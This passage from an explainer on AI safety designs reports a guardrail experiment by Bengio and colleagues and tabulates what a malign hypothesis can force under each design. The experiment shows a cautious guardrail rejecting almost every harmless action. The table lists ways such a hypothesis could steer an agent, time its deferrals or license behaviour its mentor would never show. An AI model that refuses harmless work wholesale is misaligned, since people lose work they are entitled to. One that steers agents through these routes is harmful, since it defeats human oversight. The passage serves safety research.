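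Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward patterns, in which a reward above a certain level counted as an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an α near 1, it usually underestimated the harm from actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. No hypothesis in the game was malign, so ordinary uncertainty alone made the guardrail nearly useless at its safest settings. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in the 2020 design.

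### The designs compared

Where a design has a considered set, the table assumes that the true model is in it.

| Design | What a malign hypothesis needs | What it can then do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 pessimistic agent | A place in the considered set | Condemn plans, steer the agent and time some deferrals | Make the agent overrate a plan |
| Imitation learner | A place in the considered set | Cause questions and make an action up to 1 + θ times as likely | Cause an action the mentor would never take |
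| Kosoy's voting sketch | A near tie among benign hypotheses, or few of them left | Cause questions | Decide the output while the total malign weight is at most ε |
| Golden Handcuffs | A weight of 2/(L + 1) to force a deferral, less to steer and often a majority for false promises | Steer the agent, time deferrals and make it overrate plans | Make the agent the first to cause a simple event |
| KL limit, averaged imitation | A weight of about e^(−b) for a budget of b nats | License behaviour the human would never show | Take the agent beyond its budget |
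| KL limit, lowest probabilities | A place in the considered set | Remove options, possibly all of them | License anything too far from the real mentor |
| Harm guardrail | A place in the considered set | Get harmless actions rejected, possibly all of them | Get an action accepted if its true risk exceeds the limit |
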